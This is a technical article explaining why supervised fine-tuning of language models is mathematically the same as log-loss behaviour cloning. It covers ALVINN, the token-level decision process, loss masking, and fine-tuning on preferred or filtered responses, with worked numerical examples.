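# Behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning of language models

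## Learning from demonstrations and the stages of language-model training

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy a demonstrator, such as an experienced driver. Someone records what the demonstrator did in many situations, and a learning algorithm fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's choice from the situation. During training, the model gets no score for its driving and no practice on the road. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers take a language model that can already continue text and train it further on example replies, so that it gives those replies a higher probability.

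The supervised stage of a chatbot's training seems similar to cloning a driver's steering. Whether the two are the same procedure matters mainly because there is already a literature on imitation, much of it about robots and vehicles, that covers how agents trained this way go wrong and what sort of recordings they need. If the procedures are the same, those results apply to chatbots too, wherever their assumptions hold for text.

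### States, actions and policies

Suppose a car with a forward-facing camera is driving on a country road. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, such as its position in the lane, its speed and the bend ahead. An *action* is what the driver does next, here a steering direction. A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. On a straight stretch, a sensible policy might give "straight ahead" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among slight corrections. Each action moves the car into a new state, and the full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *horizon* (H) is the number of decisions in the trajectory, so a car that picks a steering direction 25 times a second has a horizon of 1,500 for one minute of driving.

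*Reward* is a number that scores what happened, such as one point for every second spent in lane. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of reward. Behaviour cloning needs only the recorded states and actions, without any reward. In practice, the recording leaves out part of the state, because a camera doesn't capture everything. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines a policy over the history of the agent's observations and actions.

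The same terms apply to text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the policy as the language model itself. The horizon is then the number of tokens in the reply. Text differs from driving in two main ways. First, the model chooses from a very large set of actions, such as the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's first LLaMA models. Second, the current state and the action fully determine the next state. A gust of wind can push a car off the line its driver chose, but adding a token to a text always gives the old text plus that token. If a model only writes, and doesn't browse the web or run programs, it can reach an unfamiliar state partway through a reply only through the tokens it has written.

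### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early self-driving system, steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. For its first version, Dean Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads rather than on a human's driving. Each picture was labelled with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Because software had drawn the road, that turn could be calculated geometrically from any vehicle position. The network then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood.

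In that paper, Pomerleau only hoped to train the network on a human driver's example. He warned that it would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Three years later, Pomerleau (1991) put this hope into practice in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Drawing the simulated roads had taken about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads did badly on a sharp real bend. So Pomerleau used behaviour cloning in the plain sense, training the network while a person drove the van, with the camera image as the input and the person's current steering direction as the target.

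A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no view from near the edge of the road and no example of the turn that brings the van back, a flaw the earlier paper had predicted. When the network drives, it will sometimes drift, and one uncorrected slip can carry it further and further from the situations in the recording (compounding error). Pomerleau dealt with this by using software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be off-centre, and to adjust the driver's steering direction to match. Together with the original image, the shifted copies gave fifteen training examples for each frame of human driving.

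Repetitive images caused a second problem. On a long straight road, the network received hundreds of nearly identical images, lost its ability to handle curves and learned to steer straight ahead. To prevent this, the system kept a store of 200 road scenes for training. Each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten scenes that the network already handled best and five others chosen at random. After about five minutes of human driving at roughly 4 mph, the network could drive the van at up to its top speed of 20 mph, including on stretches of road not used in training.

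ALVINN's output also resembled a policy in the modern sense. The network had 30 output units, one for each steering direction, and was trained to produce a bell-shaped pattern of activation centred on the direction the driver had chosen. Pomerleau interpreted this pattern as a probability density for the correct direction.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from imitation. Fourteen out of every fifteen targets were corrections that no driver had made, and the paper reports no run without the shifted images for comparison. It does show that the fix depended on geometry, since software can calculate how to steer back when the van is half a metre too far left. Nobody has a similar formula for the correct next word after a chatbot has made a false statement halfway through an answer.

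### From base model to chatbot

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for training a chatbot: pretraining on documents, then SFT on demonstrations, then training on human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT, built from GPT-3, is a well-documented example of the last two stages and is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The table gives pretraining figures for Meta's Llama 3 and InstructGPT's figures for the other two stages.

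| Stage | Data that enters | What training does | Model that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Unlabelled documents, more than 15 trillion tokens | Raises the probability of each next token | Base model |
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts with human-written responses | Raises the probability of those responses | SFT model |
| Preference stage: reward model | Rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts | Gives higher scores to the outputs people preferred | Reward model |
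| Preference stage: reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts with no human labels | Shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly | Final chatbot |

Pretraining is already a form of imitation, in which the model learns to copy internet text. But the most likely continuation of a web page is often not what a user wants. For example, a question on a web page may well be followed by more questions instead of an answer. SFT narrows the imitation to responses written to answer a prompt. For InstructGPT, these were written by contractors from a team of 40 that OpenAI selected with a screening test. Zeng and colleagues note that developers sometimes take the responses from a large, well-trained model such as GPT-4 instead.

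In the preference stage, people compare finished outputs instead of writing their own. Leike and colleagues had argued for this kind of feedback on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, because a judge has to recognise good work but need not know how to do it. They allowed for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer is about as hard as giving one. Judging is easier again when the answer must include an explanation.

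The stages overlap in practice. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved outputs of the supervised models, but some involved outputs of models already trained with reinforcement learning, and developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons. In the main result, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That model had learned from both demonstrations and preferences, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much each contributed.

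### Two formulas

The first formula measures how far apart two policies are. For probability distributions P and Q over the same actions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose a driver at a fork goes left half the time and right half the time, while the learner goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence of driver from learner is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two agreed exactly, and infinite if the learner never turned right at all.

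KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them here gives 0.37. The two human-data stages use opposite orders. SFT amounts to minimising KL(demonstrator ‖ model), which penalises the model for giving little probability to something the demonstrator does. The preference stage usually adds a penalty on KL(model ‖ SFT model), which discourages outputs that the SFT model would hardly ever produce.

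The second formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into win probabilities. If one output has reward r₁ and another has reward r₂, then

P(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here σ is the logistic function. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to a simple model of human choice, in which a judge perceives each option's true reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, this model gives exactly the logistic formula.

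Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Because each response gets a single score, the model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### How the imitation vocabulary reached language models

Supervised fine-tuning was in use before it had that name. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and used the result as the "initial policy" for reinforcement learning. They called the summaries "human demonstrations" and the training "supervised learning". They also listed three problems with it. Raising the likelihood of human text treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. It pushes the model to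 copy poor summaries as well as good ones. And the model's input when it generates text differs from its input in training, a problem ALVINN also had.

OpenAI researchers were using the term behaviour cloning by September 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 on human-written summaries of book passages by "behavior cloning (BC)", which they explained as supervised fine-tuning with the standard cross-entropy loss, also called log loss.

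WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser, followed three months later. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explicitly equated the two terms in *WebGPT*, writing "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". The name behaviour cloning suited the task because the model chose commands that affected which page it received next. At each step it received a written summary of the current page and issued a command, such as a search, a click or a scroll. GPT-3 could not do this unaided because it had not learned which commands were valid. It was therefore trained on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser, with their commands as the targets.

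Nakano and colleagues also collected around 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. They then had the cloned model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick the best. People preferred that answer to the cloned model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, producing answers that people preferred to the cloned model's 58% of the time. The researchers took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because imitation alone should not be expected to beat the people it imitates. They acknowledged, however, that a clone might slightly outperform its demonstrators by averaging away their random mistakes.

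In the same month, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) compared imitation learning with preference modelling in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used datasets of paired responses, one good and one bad. They trained one model to imitate the good responses, using the usual loss, and a preference model to score the good response in each pair above the bad one. The preference model did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarisation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed similarly on tasks where a response is simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. The researchers found this fairly intuitive, because when quality is graded, an imitator must either learn from only the few best examples or copy many mediocre ones.

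This comparison scored both models on recognising good text, without requiring them to write any. In a typical test, the imitation model was counted as choosing the response to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. A model can do poorly on that measure and still write well, so the gap is stronger evidence about reward models than about the quality of imitated policies. The good responses were also only the better ones in each pair, which is weaker evidence of quality than having been written by an expert.

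By March 2022, when InstructGPT appeared, OpenAI's papers had switched to the term "supervised fine-tuning", although Ouyang and colleagues still described their first step as training "a supervised policy" on demonstrations. The older name, behaviour cloning, is still used for models that have to act. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) applies the method to web agents, on the grounds that people's browsing records contain a sense of where to start on an unfamiliar site and when to stop, which such agents lack. The two names now appear together in writing about chatbots. Zeng and colleagues title their recipe for the supervised stage "SFT (Supervised Fine Tuning) via Behavioral Cloning (BC)", but in the text they say only that the two are "closely related".

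## Why supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning

Supervised fine-tuning minimises exactly the same quantity as behaviour cloning when behaviour cloning uses log loss and the actions are tokens. The proof takes one definition and four lines of algebra.

### A reply as a series of decisions

The usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice is the *Markov decision process*. To states and actions it adds a rule for drawing the first state and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, define one for text, with the same states and actions as before. In symbols, if the prompt is x and the model has so far written the tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, then:

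- the state is sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)
- the action is the next token, aₜ = yₜ
- the next state is sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ), with probability 1.

A reply ends when the model generates a special end token. This token is an action like any other, so the model also learns from the demonstrator when to stop. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) treats any state containing the end token as final, so later actions leave it unchanged.

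With these definitions, one written reply becomes several training examples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the color of the sky?" and the reply "The color of the sky is blue". In the first example, the state is the question alone and the recorded action is "The". In the second, the state is the question followed by "The", and the action is "color". If each word counts as one token, the reply yields seven examples. Each has an input and a correct label, as each frame of ALVINN's training drive had a camera image and the person's steering direction.

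### The derivation

Start with behaviour cloning. Given a set of recorded trajectories, it looks for the policy π that minimises

(1) − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over every step of every trajectory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study behaviour cloning in this form, and point out that it is also the basis of language modelling.

Now put in the states and actions of the text process:

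(2) − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This is the loss for supervised fine-tuning, with only the names changed. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same loss in terms of a target that assigns probability 1 to the recorded token at each position and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the token losses for one reply add up to the loss for the reply as a whole:

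(3) − Σ log π(y | x),

where the sum now runs over whole replies. A policy that minimises this gives the recorded replies the highest possible joint probability, which is what statisticians call maximum likelihood.

For example, suppose the recorded reply is "Light blue", and the model gives "Light" a probability of 0.8 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5. The losses on the two tokens are −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and −ln 0.5 = 0.693, which add up to 0.916. The whole reply has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its loss, −ln 0.4, is also 0.916. If training raises the probability of "blue" to 0.6, the loss falls by 0.182 whether it is calculated by token or for the whole reply.

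The last line brings in the KL divergence. Write D(y | x) for the probability that the demonstrator answers prompt x with reply y. Averaged over the demonstrator's replies, the loss on that prompt is − Σ D(y | x) · log π(y | x), and the definition of KL divergence splits this into two parts:

(4) average loss = KL(D ‖ π) + entropy of D.

The entropy measures how varied the demonstrator's replies are and doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. This holds for each prompt and therefore for the average over prompts. The policy with the lowest average log loss also has the lowest average KL divergence from demonstrator to model, even if the model is too limited to match the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues reach the same result, and Sun and van der Schaar conclude that the two approaches have "exactly the same learning objective".

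Lines 1 to 3 are equal on any set of recordings, but line 4 describes an average over an unlimited supply of demonstrations. A real dataset often has one reply per prompt, in which case the loss is lowest for a model that gives each recorded reply a probability of 1. But developers want good replies to new prompts, so they rely on the model generalising before it has memorised every recorded reply.

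The algebra doesn't require the demonstrator to be good. Sun defines behaviour cloning for recordings of an optimal policy, but Foster and colleagues stress that their recordings may come from any policy. The algebra therefore also covers replies that someone kept because they won a comparison, although D then describes both how the replies were written and how they were selected.

### Covering everything the demonstrator does

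In line 4, the average is over the demonstrator's replies. If the demonstrator often gives a reply that the model would hardly ever give, the loss is large. Replies that the demonstrator would never give affect the loss only by taking up probability that could have gone to the demonstrator's replies. Training therefore pushes the model to keep some probability on everything in the recordings. Sun calls this mass-covering.

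Suppose a company's support staff answer refund requests with a formal letter half the time and a chatty note the other half. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each style as a single reply. The table compares two imperfect models.

| Model | Formal | Chatty | Muddled mixture | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to one style | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Spread over both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

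If these were the only two models, supervised fine-tuning would select the second, although 30% of its replies are muddles that no employee would send. The committed model writes a proper reply 99% of the time, but its loss is more than twice as high because it almost never writes a chatty note. The reverse KL divergence is infinite for both models, because each sometimes writes a muddle and the staff never do. If the staff sent a muddle once in a thousand replies, the reverse divergence would be lower for the committed model.

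A model that wrote each style half the time and never mixed them would do better than both, with a loss of 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore leads to mixed styles only when a model is unable to keep them apart. Text makes this easier because the earlier words of a reply are part of the state, so a capable model that has opened with "Dear Ms Patel" can continue in the same style. When a team writes the demonstrations, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the demonstrator in the formula is the whole team, and a good copy of it would write like one member in one reply and like another in the next.

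Sun infers from this spreading effect that supervised fine-tuning suits closed-ended tasks better than open-ended ones. The spreading follows from the algebra, but the inference about tasks is more speculative, and the paper doesn't test it experimentally. Covering all of the demonstrator's styles is an advantage in an open-ended task too if users are happy with any of them.

### A whole reply as a single choice

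The same training can also be described without dividing the reply into tokens. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the complete reply as one action. The horizon is then 1, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, and behaviour cloning minimises line 3 directly. In the "Light blue" example, the whole reply is one action with probability 0.4 under the model, so the loss is 0.916.

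Zhang, Gai and colleagues justify the simplification by noting that nothing outside the model intervenes between the first token and the last, and that in many tasks the reward depends only on the finished reply, for example on whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Because the one-step version has no later steps for early mistakes to spoil, they use it to study problems of imitation that have other causes.

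The one-step view, which treats a whole reply as a single action, can't show where a reply went wrong. If a model copies a digit wrongly in the second line of a calculation and reasons correctly from there, we can tell only that the reply is bad. This view also leaves out how the model chooses a reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already more than a billion possible two-token replies, and a model can give each of them a probability only because it builds the reply one token at a time.

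Treating a whole reply as a single action stops working when something other than the model contributes partway through. If a model sends a search query and then reads the results, it hasn't chosen the whole transcript, so the description has to include the separate steps. Even for plain text, anyone stating a result that depends on the horizon has to specify whether an action is a token or a whole reply, because a 500-token reply has a horizon of 500 in the first case and 1 in the second.

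### What is special about text

Because the transition rule for plain text is known and fixed, developers, unlike Pomerleau, can let a model visit thousands of new states without a road or a simulator, by having it write thousands of replies. Sun argues that this makes fine-tuning less like learning from a fixed dataset than it appears, since the developer can always run the policy. But no demonstrator is present to write the right continuation for each new state, and behaviour cloning doesn't use these states.

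The second special feature is that each state contains its full history. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a process *accretive*. Two replies that differ in one token can never reach the same state afterwards, so the possible replies form a tree. A car that drifts off-centre and steers back is back in a situation that the recording covers. A model can correct a false sentence in the next one, but the false sentence remains part of the state. Unless the demonstrations include mistakes followed by corrections, the model has no example of how to continue from such a state.

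Giving a language model the full history also helps it avoid a problem that Rohatgi and colleagues note in robotics, where a demonstrator may act on earlier events while the learner's policy takes in only the current state. The learner then can't copy the demonstrator, however much data it has. Agents with long tasks often have to drop part of the history. In *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, the input at each step is the instruction, the current screen and the agent's most recent responses within a fixed window. Anything outside the window is no longer part of the state. People who write demonstrations create a similar gap when they look up a fact and record only the answer, because the model never receives the page they consulted.

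### Other losses in older theory

The derivation depends on log loss, which behaviour cloning doesn't always use. The basic version that Foster and colleagues take from earlier theory uses 0–1 loss, the fraction of steps on which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. Sun gives the classical definition with squared loss, the squared distance between the two actions. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes log loss as the state of the art at the time and lists absolute, squared and hinge losses among the alternatives.

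The choice of loss changes which policy is best. Suppose a driver at a fork steers 30 degrees left 60% of the time and 30 degrees right 40% of the time. With log loss, the best policy goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4. With 0–1 loss, it always goes left. With squared loss, the best single steering angle is the average of the driver's choices, 6 degrees left, which steers the car off the road between the two branches.

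Squared loss has no natural meaning for tokens, because averaging two token numbers gives an unrelated token. The 0–1 loss makes sense for text but would discard most of the information in the demonstrations, since a writer can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways. Foster and colleagues observe that theorists had paid little attention to demonstrators who vary their choices, even though log loss handles them well and was already widely used. A theorem about behaviour cloning therefore applies to supervised fine-tuning only if it covers log loss. This matters most for the older error bounds, which were mainly about 0–1 loss.

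### Tokens the model did not choose

A conversation or a tool-using session contains text that the model didn't write, such as the user's messages, search results and the output of programs. In the decision process, these belong to the transitions. The model's action is to send a search query, and the next state includes whatever the search engine returned. Transitions are then no longer certain, but line 3 still works with a small addition. The log-probability of a complete recorded session is

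Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where P is the transition rule. The second sum comes out the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Rohatgi and colleagues use this fact for decision processes in general, and it also explains why behaviour cloning can train a driver without a model of the wind.

In practice, training uses *loss masking*, which multiplies the loss on each token by 1 if the model is supposed to produce that token and by 0 if it came from somewhere else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training after the pretraining stage, assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and 0 to tool results, retrieved pages and user turns. The guide warns that without the mask, a web agent learns to invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool and reading the real answer. The loss still falls smoothly,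 so the usual training charts don't reveal the problem. *AgentMath* (2025), a system that solves maths problems by writing and running code, masks the interpreter's outputs so that the model doesn't memorise them. Training on user prompts is less harmful, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it wastes part of the learning signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts.

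The algebra treats the policy and the transition rule as separate things. A language model would predict both with the same weights, so training on tool outputs could change how it acts, for better or worse. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this with the loss

− [ Σ log p(own tokens) + λ · Σ log p(tool outputs) ] / (number of own tokens + λ · number of output tokens).

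Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary masked fine-tuning. Setting it to 1 trains the model to predict the tool outputs as well, so it learns a transition rule alongside the policy. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the demonstrator. About 45% of the tokens were terminal output.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the smaller model then solved 4.5% of tasks per attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it, and the larger model solved 9.2% and 7.9%. After an identical round of reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 5.6% per attempt if it had been fine-tuned with the mask and 7.2% if it had not. The larger model still did better per attempt when fine-tuned with the mask, at 12.3% against 11.0%, but with sixteen tries at each task it solved 23.6% with masked fine-tuning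 and 27.0% without. Masked fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before it.

So training on tool outputs didn't do much harm here, and it may have preserved some knowledge of what commands do. The result doesn't refute the warning about invented pages, because the terminal always supplied the real output and the models never had to write it. The gains are also modest. The reported margins of error account for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of the 89 tasks, and a different set might have produced a different ranking.

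The division in the formula also affects whether the loss matches maximum likelihood. Dividing the entire dataset's loss by a single number doesn't change which policy minimises it. However, some training programs divide each reply's loss by that reply's own length, which gives more weight to each token of a short reply. Suppose a demonstrator is equally likely to give a 10-token reply and a 100-token one, and the two differ from the first token. The policy that minimises this loss starts the short reply ten times out of eleven instead of half the time.

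### Pretraining and the starting point

Pretraining also minimises line 2, with ordinary documents in place of replies, so it is behaviour cloning too. One difference is whom the model copies. Pretraining normally uses no mask, so a model trained on a forum page learns to predict both the person asking the question and the person answering it. Supervised fine-tuning usually masks the questions, so the model copies only the answers.

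The starting point also differs. Classical behaviour cloning often begins with random weights, so the policy learns everything from the demonstrations, and its output is close to arbitrary in situations far from all of them. Supervised fine-tuning begins with a model that can already continue almost any text. If the demonstrations contain no question about tax law, the fine-tuned model still has what it learned from documents about tax, and may present that knowledge in the style of the demonstrations. Two learners trained with the same loss on the same demonstrations can therefore end up with very different policies, especially if training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum.

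Training also isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. Zeng and colleagues point out that the guarantees for log-loss behaviour cloning assume an exact minimiser, which developers can't expect to find for a large neural network. They add that they know of no study of how missing the exact minimum affects performance.

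## Training on preferred responses instead of expert demonstrations

Fine-tuning a model on preferred responses uses the same loss as fine-tuning it on an expert's responses, but changes D, the distribution that the model learns to match. If an expert wrote every response, D is the expert's policy. If people chose the better of two outputs sampled from a model, D is that model's policy shifted toward the responses people prefer. If a program kept only the outputs that passed a test, D is the sampled model's policy restricted to outputs that pass.

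*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search the web and write reports, describes collecting expert trajectories by hand as labour-intensive, costly and hard to scale. Developers therefore fine-tune models on correct trajectories from a stronger model, or repeatedly on their own output.

### The policy behind the winners

Suppose a model with policy μ writes two responses to the same prompt, independently, and a judge picks one. A response y can win as the first draft or as the second, and the two cases are equally likely. The probability that the winner is y is therefore

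W(y) = 2 · μ(y) · Σ μ(z) · P(y beats z),

where the sum runs over all possible opponents z. The sum is the average probability that y beats a fresh draft from μ. It can't exceed 1, so selecting winners can at most double a response's probability. A response that μ never writes stays at zero, however good it would have been.

For example, suppose a model produces responses A, B and C 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. A beats another copy of A 50% of the time, B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. Its average chance of winning is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.73 + 0.3 · 0.88, or about 0.75, so its share rises from 10% to about 15%.

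| Response | Reward | Share of drafts (μ) | Average chance of winning | Share of winners | Share of losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 1 | 60% | 55% | 66% | 54% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 32% | 19% | 41% |

A perfect clone of the winners would earn an average reward of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for μ and 2 for a model that always gave response A. A better judge wouldn't help much. Even if A won every comparison with B or C, it would make up only 19% of the winners, because 81% of pairs don't contain it.

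Supervised fine-tuning uses only the "share of winners" column, where B is more than four times as common as A, mainly because μ produced it so often. Comparing each response's share of winners with its share of losers would rank the responses correctly, since A is three times as common among winners as among losers, B is 1.2 times as common, and C is half as common.

Training on preferred responses also discards how much better each one was, since every winner counts as one example whether it was far better than the other draft or barely different. In 9% of pairs both drafts are C, and the judge has to prefer one of them. Those pairs supply nearly half of the C responses that the model learns to imitate.

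Developers can repeat the process by drawing new pairs from the clone, but they have to collect a new set of comparisons each time. In the example, a second round gives shares of about 22%, 67% and 11%.

### Preferred responses in the DPO paper

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of cloning as a baseline called Preferred-FT. Their own method, DPO, trains the policy directly on both responses in each pair.

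One of their tasks was summarising Reddit posts. Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, all started from the same model, which had already learned from human-written summaries. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones. At each method's best settings, it preferred DPO's summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Preferred-FT didn't significantly improve on the starting model. This is unsurprising given the formula for winners, since the pairs came from a similarly trained model and selecting the winners could at most double the probability of that model's best summaries.

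For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used the same procedure for a different purpose, to create the reference policy that DPO needs. Ideally, this policy is the model that wrote the response pairs. But they used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unidentified language model, and that model was unavailable. They instead fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses.

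The aim was to bring the reference closer to the missing policy. But by the formula, a model trained on winners moves towards W, the distribution of winners, rather than μ, the distribution of all drafts. In the example above, the drafts were split 10%, 60% and 30%, and the reference would be split 15%, 66% and 19%. Training on winners and losers together would recover μ, because every draft is one or the other.

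The cloned dialogue model could produce good responses, but not reliably. When Rafailov and colleagues drew 128 responses from it and used a reward model to choose the best, the chosen responses were about as good as those of a model trained with DPO. They considered this method impractical for everyday use because the model has to generate many full responses to every question.

### Why cloning winners falls short

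Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, offer an explanation for why fine-tuning on chosen responses does worse than RLHF, which trains on preferences using a reward model and reinforcement learning. They argue that the two methods should in theory lead to the same policy, but only with complete coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation. In practice, the mass-covering loss of supervised fine-tuning keeps probability on the dataset's many mediocre responses, while RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, which concentrates probability on a smaller set of high-reward responses.

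The spreading effect is real, but the claim about a shared optimum depends on an approximation. In their derivation, Xiao and colleagues replace the reference policy with an equal chance of each response in the recorded pair. Without this approximation, the two methods have different optima in the A, B, C example. An RLHF stage with the true rewards and a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies each response's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales. This gives about 28%, 61% and 11%, instead of the winners' 15%, 66% and 19%. A weaker penalty would shift the policy further towards A. So part of the gap would remain even with unlimited data and computation.

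### Keeping only what passes

A filter can change a policy much more than a single comparison can. If c(y) is the chance that response y passes and p is the overall pass rate, the kept responses follow the distribution

F(y) = μ(y) · c(y) / p.

When only 5% of drafts pass, a response that always passes becomes twenty times as likely. Developers can also draw n responses to each prompt and train on the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n cloning. This can make a response up to n times as likely. With a perfect scorer, response A from the earlier example would make up 34% of the training data for n = 4 and 81% for n = 16. Drawing the extra responses takes more computation during training, but the finished model needs to write only one response to each prompt.

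*CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, uses filtered cloning in rounds. In each round, the developers fine-tune on all the verified trajectories collected so far, restarting from the same base checkpoint to keep the model from drifting. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks to improve the agent beyond the point where cloning plateaus.

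The need for that last stage is consistent with earlier experience. *Agent Q* (2024) describes filtered fine-tuning as simple and relatively successful, but reports that it tended to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, especially reasoning. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), one reason is that training only on successes keeps the model close to the policy that generated them, which limits its progress until developers draw new samples. The paper also notes that removing failures makes training more stable, because an objective that lowers their probability can keep lowering it without limit.

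A filter also removes any prompt for which every draft fails, and these may be the prompts where the model most needs training. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to fill this gap. The student model is normally trained by reinforcement learning on groups of its own answers. When every answer in a group fails, comparing them gives no training signal, so the method adds supervised fine-tuning on a correct solution from the teacher, together with token-by-token guidance.

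### A lower bound on expected reward

Training on successes is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) builds on older work in robotics and control to show that this training maximises a lower bound on expected reward.

Let R(y) be 1 if a response succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward of policy π on one prompt is J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y). The recorded responses came from μ, so we multiply and divide by μ(y):

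J(π) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / μ(y)] · R(y).

This requires μ to give some probability to every response that π might write. Next comes a standard inequality, x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x. The two sides are equal only at x = 1. Applying it to the ratio in brackets gives

J(π) ≥ Σ μ(y) · R(y) · [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)].

Only log π(y) depends on the model being trained, and R(y) removes the failures. The right-hand side is therefore

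p · (average of log π(y) over the successes) + a constant,

where p is μ's success rate. The average is minus the loss for fine-tuning on successes, so lowering that loss raises a floor under the expected reward. The constant matters here. Log-probabilities are never positive and rewards are never negative, so without the constant the inequality would be true of every policy and would tell us very little.

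If training starts with π equal to μ, every ratio is 1 and the floor equals the expected reward. Any policy that raises the floor therefore has an expected reward at least as high as μ's. The floor and the expected reward also have the same slope at that point, so the first small training step is the same as in reinforcement learning.

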